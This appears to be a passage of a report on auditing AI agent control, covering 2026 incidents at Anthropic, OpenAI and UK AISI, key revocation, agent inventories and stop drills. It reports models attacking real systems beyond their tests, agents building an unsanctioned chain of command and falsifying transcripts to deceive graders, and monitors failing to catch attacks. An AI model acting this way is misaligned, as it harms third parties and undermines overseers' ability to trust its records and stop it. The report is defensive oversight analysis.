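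The search detected six cases in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but it could have missed some. If it had an 80% chance of detecting each case, the expected total would be 6 / 0.8 = 7.5, so there would probably be one or two more.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, a single run from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The first review missed it because the run was not among the 141,006 examined. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they had overlooked a whole set with internet access. The sensitivity calculation corrects only for cases that a reviewer looks at and fails to recognise, so no correction based on the six known cases could have shown how many transcripts were missing or what they contained.

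Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

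Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search's sensitivity, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The check was also easier to pass because Anthropic knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. The first scan could have missed an incident that left no trace of internet access, such as the misuse of an internal credential. Anthropic doesn't mention customers' use of its models among the material it searched.

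The rate of one in 23,500 also depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity. Most of the 141,006 runs may never have had an open connection. Every run in AISI's hacking exercise had one, and Mythos 5's rate there was nine in 43, almost 5,000 times as high. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because AISI counted failed attempts as well as break-ins. Still, the low figure is poor evidence that a model with internet access would rarely misuse it.

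### Operational failure or misaligned model

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It had told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into a computer. A model that believed this could reasonably treat every system it found as part of the exercise. The models used only basic techniques, pursued only the assigned task and did not deliberately escape from the test environment. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all three incidents.

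The July account already contained some of the evidence against this view. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

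By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both kinds of failure. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, because its only evidence was what the models had written in their reasoning.

Most of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in an old transcript, sometimes after editing what it has seen, and observe what it does next. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Resampling also weakened the most reassuring result from July. The internal research model had stopped by itself, but it continued in most of the reruns, so its original decision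 to stop may have been luck.

Both explanations can be right, since an operator needs a closed connection and a model that respects limits when the connection is open. Anthropic still says that isolation would have prevented the incidents, and it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks. But fixing the network alone does not seem to be enough, because in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

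Within a day, transcripts showed much of what the models had done. Explaining why they did it took six weeks, and the explanation changed during that time. The description of events also changed somewhat in September, when Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had not mentioned.

### The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

Anthropic was investigating itself, but OpenAI had outside investigators on site. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days there examining the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

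Wijk and colleagues found that the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board were taking part.

The agents had also built a chain of command that no person had set up. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Nine of the 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that came from this agent. An operator that listed only the subagents started through its own software would have missed these relationships.

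The investigators also estimated how much of the activity their records covered, which few incident reports do. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even finding the action behind all 100 messages would, by itself, show only that the share was at least 97%, at 95% confidence. Because many transcripts lacked short passages, the investigators estimated that they could read slightly over 90% of the activity.

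The investigators got this coverage only on their third visit, when they received 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for use of the board. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. Transcripts selected that way can show how an attack worked, but not what share of agents joined it. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit.

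### Falsified records

Agents had falsified some of the recorded actions or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. This is the most important finding for anyone who wants to measure control. Every falsification the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. The agents were trying to deceive an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering never mentioned deceiving people.

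The true share could be higher than 7%, because successful falsifications go unnoticed. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but they could not measure how many they might have missed. Some agents also aimed to delete earlier entries from their transcripts. Nobody saw an agent succeed, but the investigators could not rule it out.

Falsified records can make a measure wrong even when it looks sound. An auditor might calculate from the transcripts that 3% of agents broke a rule. With thousands of runs, the margin of error would be narrow, but it would account only for chance, not for agents that broke the rule and falsely recorded that they had followed it. More transcripts of the same kind would narrow the margin without correcting the error.

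An audit needs records that the audited system cannot write to. Moving the log to a separate computer is not enough if the agent controls the machine that reports to it, because the agent could send false reports. The operator needs to record events where the agent cannot interfere, such as on the network equipment that carries its traffic or the servers that run the model. An auditor can then compare these records with the transcript. If the transcript shows an idle agent while the network records show a large upload, at least one of them is wrong.

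The people who receive an agent's traffic hold another set of records. Hugging Face's logs were outside OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI's agents would have had to compromise them separately to make the two sets of records agree. But an agent can sometimes alter outside records too. In AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier activity on the software platform GitHub to look harmless after somebody questioned it in public.

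A related weakness is that Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because there was far too much material for three people to read. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if they had. Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

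### An alert from outside the transcript

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began checking agent activity within minutes. It found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.

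AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unauthorised behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the time to detect was about three days, much shorter than in Anthropic's incidents. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself. An agent that did its damage through ordinary web traffic might not have triggered an alert.

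AISI then examined all 122 runs, which covered seven models, and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Like Anthropic, AISI reviewed older records. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 past evaluation transcripts containing almost four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of METR's own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Calculating an upper bound on how often such hacking occurred would require knowing the number of runs and the sensitivity of the scan.

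### How independent the outside reviews were

Wijk and colleagues call their investigation independent, and the terms they disclose give reasons both to accept and to question that description. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and supplied the data. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI added about whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. It had, since an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms, and it commented on the draft.

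The investigators took no payment. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, but only for the analysis. They could say when a redaction mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report points out. They also published the limitations a critic would need to know. Their conclusions therefore seem to be their own, but OpenAI largely decided what evidence they could use.

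The lack of access to the research model particularly limited the investigation, because nobody could repeat the resampling that changed Anthropic's view of its incidents. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, which fits its decision to lock the weights after the attack. An operator that shuts down a dangerous model may need to keep a secured copy that investigators can run under strict isolation.

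METR has worked under several other arrangements, which affect how much readers can infer from its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much greater access, but its redactions were also much more extensive. That assessment concerns how much AI speeds up research, not loss of control.

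| METR's subject | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, not the main model | Could redact; METR could disclose this |
| Anthropic's August risk report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| AI research at Anthropic | High | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
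| Anthropic's four incidents | Transcripts from a wider period, and staff free to share confidential information | Not announced |

Giving investigators greater access can leave readers with less evidence they can check, because more of what the investigators see is confidential. METR could still publish its main conclusions about AI research at Anthropic, but outsiders have to trust its judgement of the underlying material.

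The last arrangement in the table would be the first outside check on Anthropic's search. Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. But the agreement had an effect before the investigation began, because Anthropic discovered the overlooked transcripts while assembling material for METR.

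### Who can compel records and who must ask

METR depends on companies' consent for all of this. AISI is a government body, but it also depends largely on consent because it receives access to advanced models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News notes. AISI had an advantage in its own incident because it had run the agents and held the transcripts, whereas it would have to ask the company for access to investigate an incident inside one. AISI and Anthropic analysed Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's incident separately and published on the same day, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

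Victims have full access to their own logs, but an attack from an operator's systems does not by itself give them the right to inspect the operator's logs. They could seek a court order, but only if they knew whom to sue. Operators must sometimes request logs from others too. Anthropic's affected evaluations, for example, ran in a partner's environment. The company has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor them in real time.

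The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act, which lets it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that refuse or give misleading answers. Its AI Office began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks in the autumn. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

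It is uncertain how far these powers extend to the incidents. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) dispute the Act's reach, and some argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. That argument looks stronger for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using. If it succeeds, outside scrutiny of internal tests in Europe will depend mostly on what companies agree to show.

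Legal powers also can't produce records that nobody kept or correct those that an agent has falsified. If the Commission had ordered Anthropic in July to hand over every relevant transcript, the company could have complied in good faith and still left out the January incident, because it did not yet know those transcripts were relevant. An investigator who can compel disclosure should therefore demand the operator's full index of runs and the network records first, and use them to check whether the transcripts are complete.

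## Field data on access keys, agent inventories and the ability to stop agents

In March 2026 an outside attacker, not an AI system, stole one of METR's API keys and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits for publicly available models. According to METR, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server when a fault in the software for managing them silently switched off the login requirement, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker got the key from one of the agents and added a login to the server that allowed them to return later.

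METR gives three reasons why it did not notice the theft sooner. Its staff were accustomed to heavy usage, because they often run large evaluations that consume many tokens and produce strange errors even when nothing is wrong. The internal dashboard was incomplete and did not show everyone which requests had hit usage limits. There was also no spending limit, as the model's developer had given METR the credits for free and keys of this kind had no setting for one.

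### Unexplained use as an indicator

METR discovered the theft when it recognised that a large increase in use did not belong to any evaluation. An operator could check for this every day by calculating

unexplained use = metered use − use that named projects can explain

Suppose an operator normally uses $100,000 worth of model access a day, with a standard deviation of $20,000. A thief who adds $28,600 a day raises the total by only 1.4 standard deviations, which looks like a busy day. But suppose the operator can normally attribute all but $5,000 of the total to its projects, and this remainder has a standard deviation of $2,000. The theft raises the remainder to $33,600, 14 standard deviations above normal. The share of use that the operator can attribute falls from 95% to 74%. This share measures coverage by activity instead of by agents or keys.

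The metered usage figure should come from the model provider, since an intruder on the operator's systems can't easily change it. Each project should calculate its share from its own records of what it ran. If projects accept whatever the bill assigns to them, a thief's usage will be counted as theirs. A separate key for each project makes it easier to compare the provider's figure with the projects' records.

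The indicator misses a thief who uses less than the normal remainder. It also misses a subagent that exceeds its instructions while working for a named project, because the use is attributed to that project. The operator's meter doesn't record the use of stolen weights on somebody else's machine.

Organisations that use little AI hardly need the subtraction, because the total bill can be enough to reveal a theft. A small company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI, but charges on a stolen Google key reached about $82,000 in two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The total would have revealed the theft, but the company needed a way to stop the spending before anyone checked the bill.

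### How caps and expiry dates limit the loss

A spending cap limits how much a thief can use each day, and an expiry date limits the number of days. If the thief would otherwise spend r dollars a day, the cap is c dollars a day and the key has T days left, the loss is at most

T × min(r, c)

The table applies this to a thief who spends as fast as METR's did.

| Daily cap | Key works for 21 days | Key works for 7 days | Key works for 1 day |
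|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $200,000 | $28,600 |
| $2,000 | $42,000 | $14,000 | $2,000 |

The expiry date protects the operator only if the thief can't get the next key. METR's attacker had a login to the server where the researcher kept the key, so replacing the key daily on the same server might not have helped. The spending cap has to apply to the whole account if the stolen key can create others. It also limits only the cost, and a thief who wants one secret document may need just a few cents' worth of use.

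A cap can interrupt legitimate work when the thief uses up the allowance, but this may also reveal the theft. METR has since added spending alerts where it could and made its credentials expire sooner. An alert is less disruptive than a cap, but it limits the loss only if somebody responds.

### How long leaked keys keep working

Many organisations publish their keys by accident, for instance in the code that a website sends to visitors' browsers. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including AWS and OpenAI. They tested each key with a harmless request. Archived copies of the sites showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. That average excludes keys that their owners had quickly revoked, and it doesn't count any time that the working keys stayed valid afterwards.

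A long time can pass between a key leaking, its owner discovering the leak, the owner revoking the key and the access ending. Of 53 site owners who acknowledged a warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had not known about the leak. Within 14 days of the warnings, the number of keys visible on the websites fell by 50%, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 (56%) still worked. Many owners had apparently deleted the key from the page and thought that solved the problem, but anyone who had copied the key or found it in an archive could still use it.

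Truffle Security's *Most publicly leaked keys are never revoked* reports that owners revoked, within 31 days, about 25% of keys leaked on GitHub. The company sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its figure is close to the academic one.

Raw counts of leaks are less useful. Another vendor, GitGuardian, counted 23.8 million secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that this count depends on what the detector recognises, and that detecting a key does not show that it worked.

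An attacker can find a leaked key long before its owner revokes it. In *How bad can it git?* (2019), researchers searched GitHub for newly leaked keys and found them after a median of 20 seconds. An attacker could be as fast, though this figure doesn't show how quickly attackers usually find keys. An owner who revokes a key the same afternoon therefore can't assume that nobody has used it.

### When revocation takes effect

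The security company Aikido measured what it calls the revocation window, the time between deleting a key and the last request that the service accepts. In each of ten trials, it created a Google API key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until the key stopped working. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* reports that deleted keys worked for up to 23 minutes, although Google's console immediately showed them as deleted. Ten trials show that the delay exists but don't establish its maximum. An eleventh trial under the same conditions would have a one in 11 chance of taking longer than all of them.

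At the rate of use in the METR theft, 23 minutes would cost about $460. The greater danger is that a thief uses that time to create another credential. Aikido cites an earlier finding that deleted AWS keys kept working for about four seconds and could still be used to create new credentials during that time.

Tokens can also keep working after the key that issued them is deleted. Suppose a key can issue tokens that last 12 hours, and a service accepts the key for 23 minutes after its owner deletes it. A thief who requests a token at the last moment has access for 12 hours and 23 minutes after the deletion. If a token can be renewed or can create further credentials, access has no such limit. The agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI in July 2026 used a stolen key that could issue new credentials.

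Some software also checks permissions only when it starts, so it may keep using a permission after the operator has revoked it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that an attacker can exploit such an outdated approval. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request and replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the job ends.

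### Surveys of agent inventories

An operator must know which agents it runs before it can decide which keys to revoke. The evidence on whether operators know this comes mostly from surveys paid for by companies that sell ways to find or control agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. TechInformed reports that the research firm EMA surveyed 202 decision-makers for another vendor, Cequence. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* gives the results on inventories. The identity company Okta surveyed 306 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights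 2026* (2026).

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | High confidence that they can see their agents | 68% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year | 82% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Have a formal process for retiring agents | 21% |
| EMA for Cequence | Have an automated, central inventory | 53% |
| EMA for Cequence | Have a manual inventory | 18% |
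| EMA for Cequence | Have only partial visibility | 28% |
| Okta | Confident that they can identify all their agents | 47% |
| Okta | Confident that they can centrally control what agents access | 46% |

The first two rows show why confidence is a poor measure. Since 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have been highly confident and also discovered an agent they hadn't known about. The Alliance's headline says that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents, but the respondents were reporting agents they had already found. An organisation that searches thoroughly will find more of them, and some of the other 18% may not have looked.

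Survey results also depend on wording. In the January survey, 65% reported an "AI agent-related" incident in the past year. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent. Detecting and responding to these incidents took hours or days.

Self-reports probably overstate control because nobody can report an agent they don't know about, and security managers are partly assessing their own work. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access required for the task. The sponsors have an interest in understating control, since vendors sell more if customers believe they lack it. These biases may not cancel out, so the percentages are better evidence that the problem is common than of its size.

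An operator may also know that an agent exists without knowing who owns it. The nearest result comes from a survey by ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, in which 20% of respondents did not know who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. That question concerns responsibility at the top of the organisation, so an operator that could answer it might still be unable to find the person who started a particular agent.

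### Whether organisations can stop their agents

In its poll of more than 3,400 professionals, ISACA also asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Some 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA reports that in Europe, 59% did not know and 21% expected to do it within half an hour. ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI auditing and security, so it too benefits from evidence of a skills shortage.

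A "don't know" answer shows only that the respondent lacks the information. An auditor may not know how long a shutdown takes even though the engineer on call does. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps* (2026) reports that 39% did not even know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

Those who did give a time may have been too optimistic. ISACA reports that only 12% had a documented shutdown process that their organisation regularly tested. Even if all of them were among the 32% who expected to stop a system within an hour, the other 20%, nearly two thirds of that group, gave their estimate without such a process.

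Some of the difficulty comes from the products themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented stop option, although they can act autonomously. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staff may hesitate to do either when only one agent is misbehaving, which delays the stop even if the switch works instantly.

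The Index also found that 12 agents either offered no usage monitoring or notified users only when they reached a limit. Customers of these products would have trouble calculating unexplained use. The Index relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents, so some products may have undocumented stop controls, and some documented controls may not work.

### Checking the agent register against other records

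A proper audit starts with the operator's register of agents and compares it with records that other systems produce, since each record has different gaps. The six agencies recommend regularly reconciling the register with the agents actually running.

| Record | Agents it should show | Agents it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent register | Those that staff declared | Those that nobody declared |
| Identity records | Those with their own credentials | Those that use a person's login or a shared key |
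| Usage and billing | Those that use the operator's paid or metered accounts | Those on private accounts or local open-weight models |
| Network logs | Those on the operator's network | Those on outside machines |

In Okta's survey, 21% of organisations used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions to govern agents' access. A scan of METR's own network would have missed the researcher's personal server, but the model developer's meter recorded the use of the key.

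Suppose the register lists 200 agents and the other three records together show 230 running agents, of which 170 match an entry in the register. The auditor has found 60 unregistered agents and 30 entries with no sign of a running agent. Those 30 agents may be idle, retired or running undetected. The register covers 74% of the running agents that the auditor could see, and capture-recapture can help estimate how many running agents are on none of the lists. The auditor should also ask each registered owner to confirm that the agent is theirs and still needed, because an entry that names a former employee is not much better than no entry.

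The agencies also recommend denying access to any agent or key that is not in the register. This would make undeclared agents easier to find, because each refused request leaves a record. It works only for services that check the register, so it can't reveal an agent that uses only outside websites and an employee's private account.

Official standards for such registers are still at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). Its questions cover how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, connect an agent's identity to a person's, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The proposed project would initially cover agents inside companies, but not external agents from untrusted sources. According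 to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), NIST received more than 600 responses, which have shaped its plans for a demonstration project.

### Revoking a sample of credentials

The auditor should next revoke a random sample of credentials and measure how long each one keeps working. As in Aikido's trials, this means sending harmless requests with each credential until the service refuses them. The requests should continue for a while afterwards, in case some of the service's other machines still accept the credential. The auditor should also issue a token from each key before revoking it and check when the token stops working.

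To avoid interrupting real work, the auditor can create duplicate keys with the same permissions and revoke those. But duplicates can't show whether an old program has stored an approval that it no longer checks, so the sample should also include some real keys, revoked when their owners can tolerate an interruption. The auditor should test every key that can create other keys, because these are too important to test only a sample.

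If 60 randomly chosen keys all stop working within an hour, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of its listed keys would take longer. The result doesn't cover unlisted keys.

### Unannounced stop drills

A stop drill tests the staff as well as the software. In one possible design, the auditor starts a harmless agent at a random hour, including nights and weekends. The agent starts subagents on several machines, schedules a job for later and regularly writes a recognisable marker to a test file. The auditor records when staff notice the agents, when they decide to stop them and when the last marker appears, which gives separate times for detecting, deciding and stopping. One or two senior people need to know about the drill so they can prevent an unnecessary emergency, but the responders should not be told.

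No operator appears to have published the results of such a drill on AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing activity after an alert, but this is a procedure, not a test result. It also covers a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and blocks the agent's credentials. The vendor promises that a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but customers would need a drill to check this in their own systems.

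The closest published results are about detection. Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks through its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught eight every time. The other 12 must each have been caught between one and nine times, so on average a single run caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. An operator that tests its monitoring by planting one attack once could therefore pass or fail by luck. Repeating the drill reduces this uncertainty only slowly. After 12 successful monthly drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

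A drill should also include the restart. In May 2026, after a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR turned off nearly all its public services. One of them had a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, and METR put it back online a few days later without noticing. An independent researcher eventually reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered it.

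## What can be seen from outside the operator

Checking a register, revoking sample keys or running a stop drill requires the operator's cooperation. Researchers, journalists and victims often have to work without it, and an operator is also an outsider when its model runs on someone else's machine. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues examined how much outsiders could detect through open-source intelligence (collecting and analysing publicly available information).

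The five researchers spent twelve weeks reviewing literature and conducting 14 interviews with security engineers, investigators and AI safety researchers, working from two threat models. In "Power-Seeking Agent", an AI agent escapes its developer, acquires machines and money, and copies itself. In "Institutional Compromise", an agent with legitimate access, for instance to a defence ministry's supply chain, goes beyond what its operator intended. They consider institutional compromise the more immediate danger because it requires only existing capabilities. Their example is a coding agent at AWS that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An outsider could notice such an outage without being able to tell that an agent had caused it.

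### Twelve traces

The study lists 12 traces that a system outside its operator's control might leave. It rates each for feasibility (how reliably an analyst could detect it with current methods) and value (how much it would reveal). The ratings are working judgements based on the interviews and the literature, not measurements.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of misbehaviour that users post | High | High |
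| Output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
| Traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or replication across infrastructure | Low (high with regulators' access) | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Public code, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
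| Incident databases | High | Medium |
| Vendors' security and supply chains | Medium | Medium |
| Habits of agents, such as a preferred cloud provider | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Replication can leave traces in public records. A copy that sets up its own servers may register domain names and obtain security certificates, and analysts can search logs of both. If several new servers share a naming pattern or a hosting company, one system may have created them all. But a copy that only makes outgoing connections needs neither a domain name nor a certificate. Most other relevant network data is private, which explains the low feasibility rating. This also weakens the claim in the study's summary that outsiders can monitor replication without help from AI developers or security services.

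Leaked keys are much easier to find. A leaked key shows that access was possible, but not whether anybody used it. An outsider who finds one can tell the operator exactly which key to cancel, though the operator may not act on the warning, as Demir and colleagues found. One person interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected public code to reveal less about agents in future, because programmers increasingly keep AI-modified code to themselves when they don't trust its quality.

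### Why the type of hosting matters

The traces depend on where the model and the agent run. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds detailed records | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation runs its own agent in the cloud | The organisation and the model provider | Misconfigured dashboards, exposed log files, staff use of unapproved tools |
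| A vendor embeds an agent in its product | The vendor; customers get a filtered view | The vendor's general security, published lists of software components |
| Hybrid: the agent runs locally and the model in the cloud | The customer has the agent's actions, the provider has the requests | Connections to the provider's addresses |
| Agent and model both run locally | The owner of the machine, if anybody | Flaws or leaked data in public code |

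The study concludes that outsiders can see less as models move from the cloud to local machines, though it also describes the cloud arrangement as almost entirely opaque to them except when the organisation makes a mistake. The larger change is in who could be asked for records. A regulator or a victim can approach a cloud provider that has logged the requests, but with a local model there may be no such company, and the only person with records may be the one hiding the copy.

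A vendor's embedded agent may work inside hundreds of customers' systems, and only the vendor can compare its behavior across them. If the agent exceeds its instructions at 50 customers, each may see one odd event and treat it as a local fault.

### Is traffic to model providers the best detection point?

Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to model providers the most reliable detection point currently. Frontier models need so much hardware that few companies run them, and an agent that relies on a frontier model has to contact one of those companies at every step. The claim rests largely on one interviewee, a cybersecurity director, and the study's own table lists the method's feasibility as only medium.

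Encryption hides the content of these requests, but whoever runs the network can see which addresses a machine contacts. The general public usually can't, so this is hardly open-source evidence, and the study likens it to signals intelligence. The amount of traffic is also unremarkable. The study estimates that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens a day at a cost of about $75. At four bytes per token, that is 20 megabytes, about as much as a minute of online video, although the prompts would add to it. A security engineer told the researchers that years of attempts to flag abnormal server behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded".

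The claim also assumes that capable agents need a large provider. An interviewee who builds AI products said that models on hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". Two newer demonstrations weaken this assumption. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes one at the University of Toronto in June 2026, where researchers showed that freely available local models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Palisade Research carried out the other with a 27-billion-parameter model. These experiments don't show that small models can match the best ones, so an agent that needs frontier reasoning may still have to contact a provider.

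Monitoring traffic to the developer's service would miss a stolen copy of the model's weights, because a thief can run it on rented processors without contacting the developer. The method is much better suited to forgotten keys, which are useless unless somebody connects to the provider. But the provider already sees each connection and knows which key it used, so an outside observer adds little.

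### Internet scans

Outsiders can detect local models if their owners leave them open to the internet. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone connect. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for such servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The search recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

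The total is cumulative, and 36% of the hosts appeared only once. The scanners made about 24,700 observations a day on average, so they recorded at most that many different hosts on a typical day. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the observations. Some of the others may be home computers counted again under new addresses, since internet providers often change customers' addresses.

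Counts also depend on the search tool. According to insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the security team Cisco Talos used the search engine Shodan to find 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025, and the same query returned more than 25,000 in April 2026. The blog attributes part of the increase to Shodan getting better at recognising the software.

Scanners have also counted installations of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can act on its user's email and other accounts. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, less than a week after there were about 1,000. Censys searched for control pages with either of two earlier names of the program in their titles, so it would have missed any page that already had the new name. The security company SecurityScorecard later found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to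 Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. An operator that counted addresses would have missed more than a quarter of the instances.

An exposed machine is one that strangers can reach, but its owner may still have all four powers over it. Most of the OpenClaw pages that Censys found still required a token before a visitor could do anything. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that SecurityScorecard considered 12,812 instances vulnerable to remote takeover, but this figure doesn't measure actual takeovers. Similarly, 48% of the Ollama hosts advertised that their models could use tools, which doesn't show that anyone had connected those tools to something important.

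Scans can also miss uncontrolled machines. Many OpenClaw users reportedly reach their assistants through a tunnel that hides the assistants from scanners, and a person with a stolen model could do the same. Scans therefore give neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of uncontrolled systems. An operator can use them to find machines to test for a particular model, but a thief's machine is among the least likely to show up.

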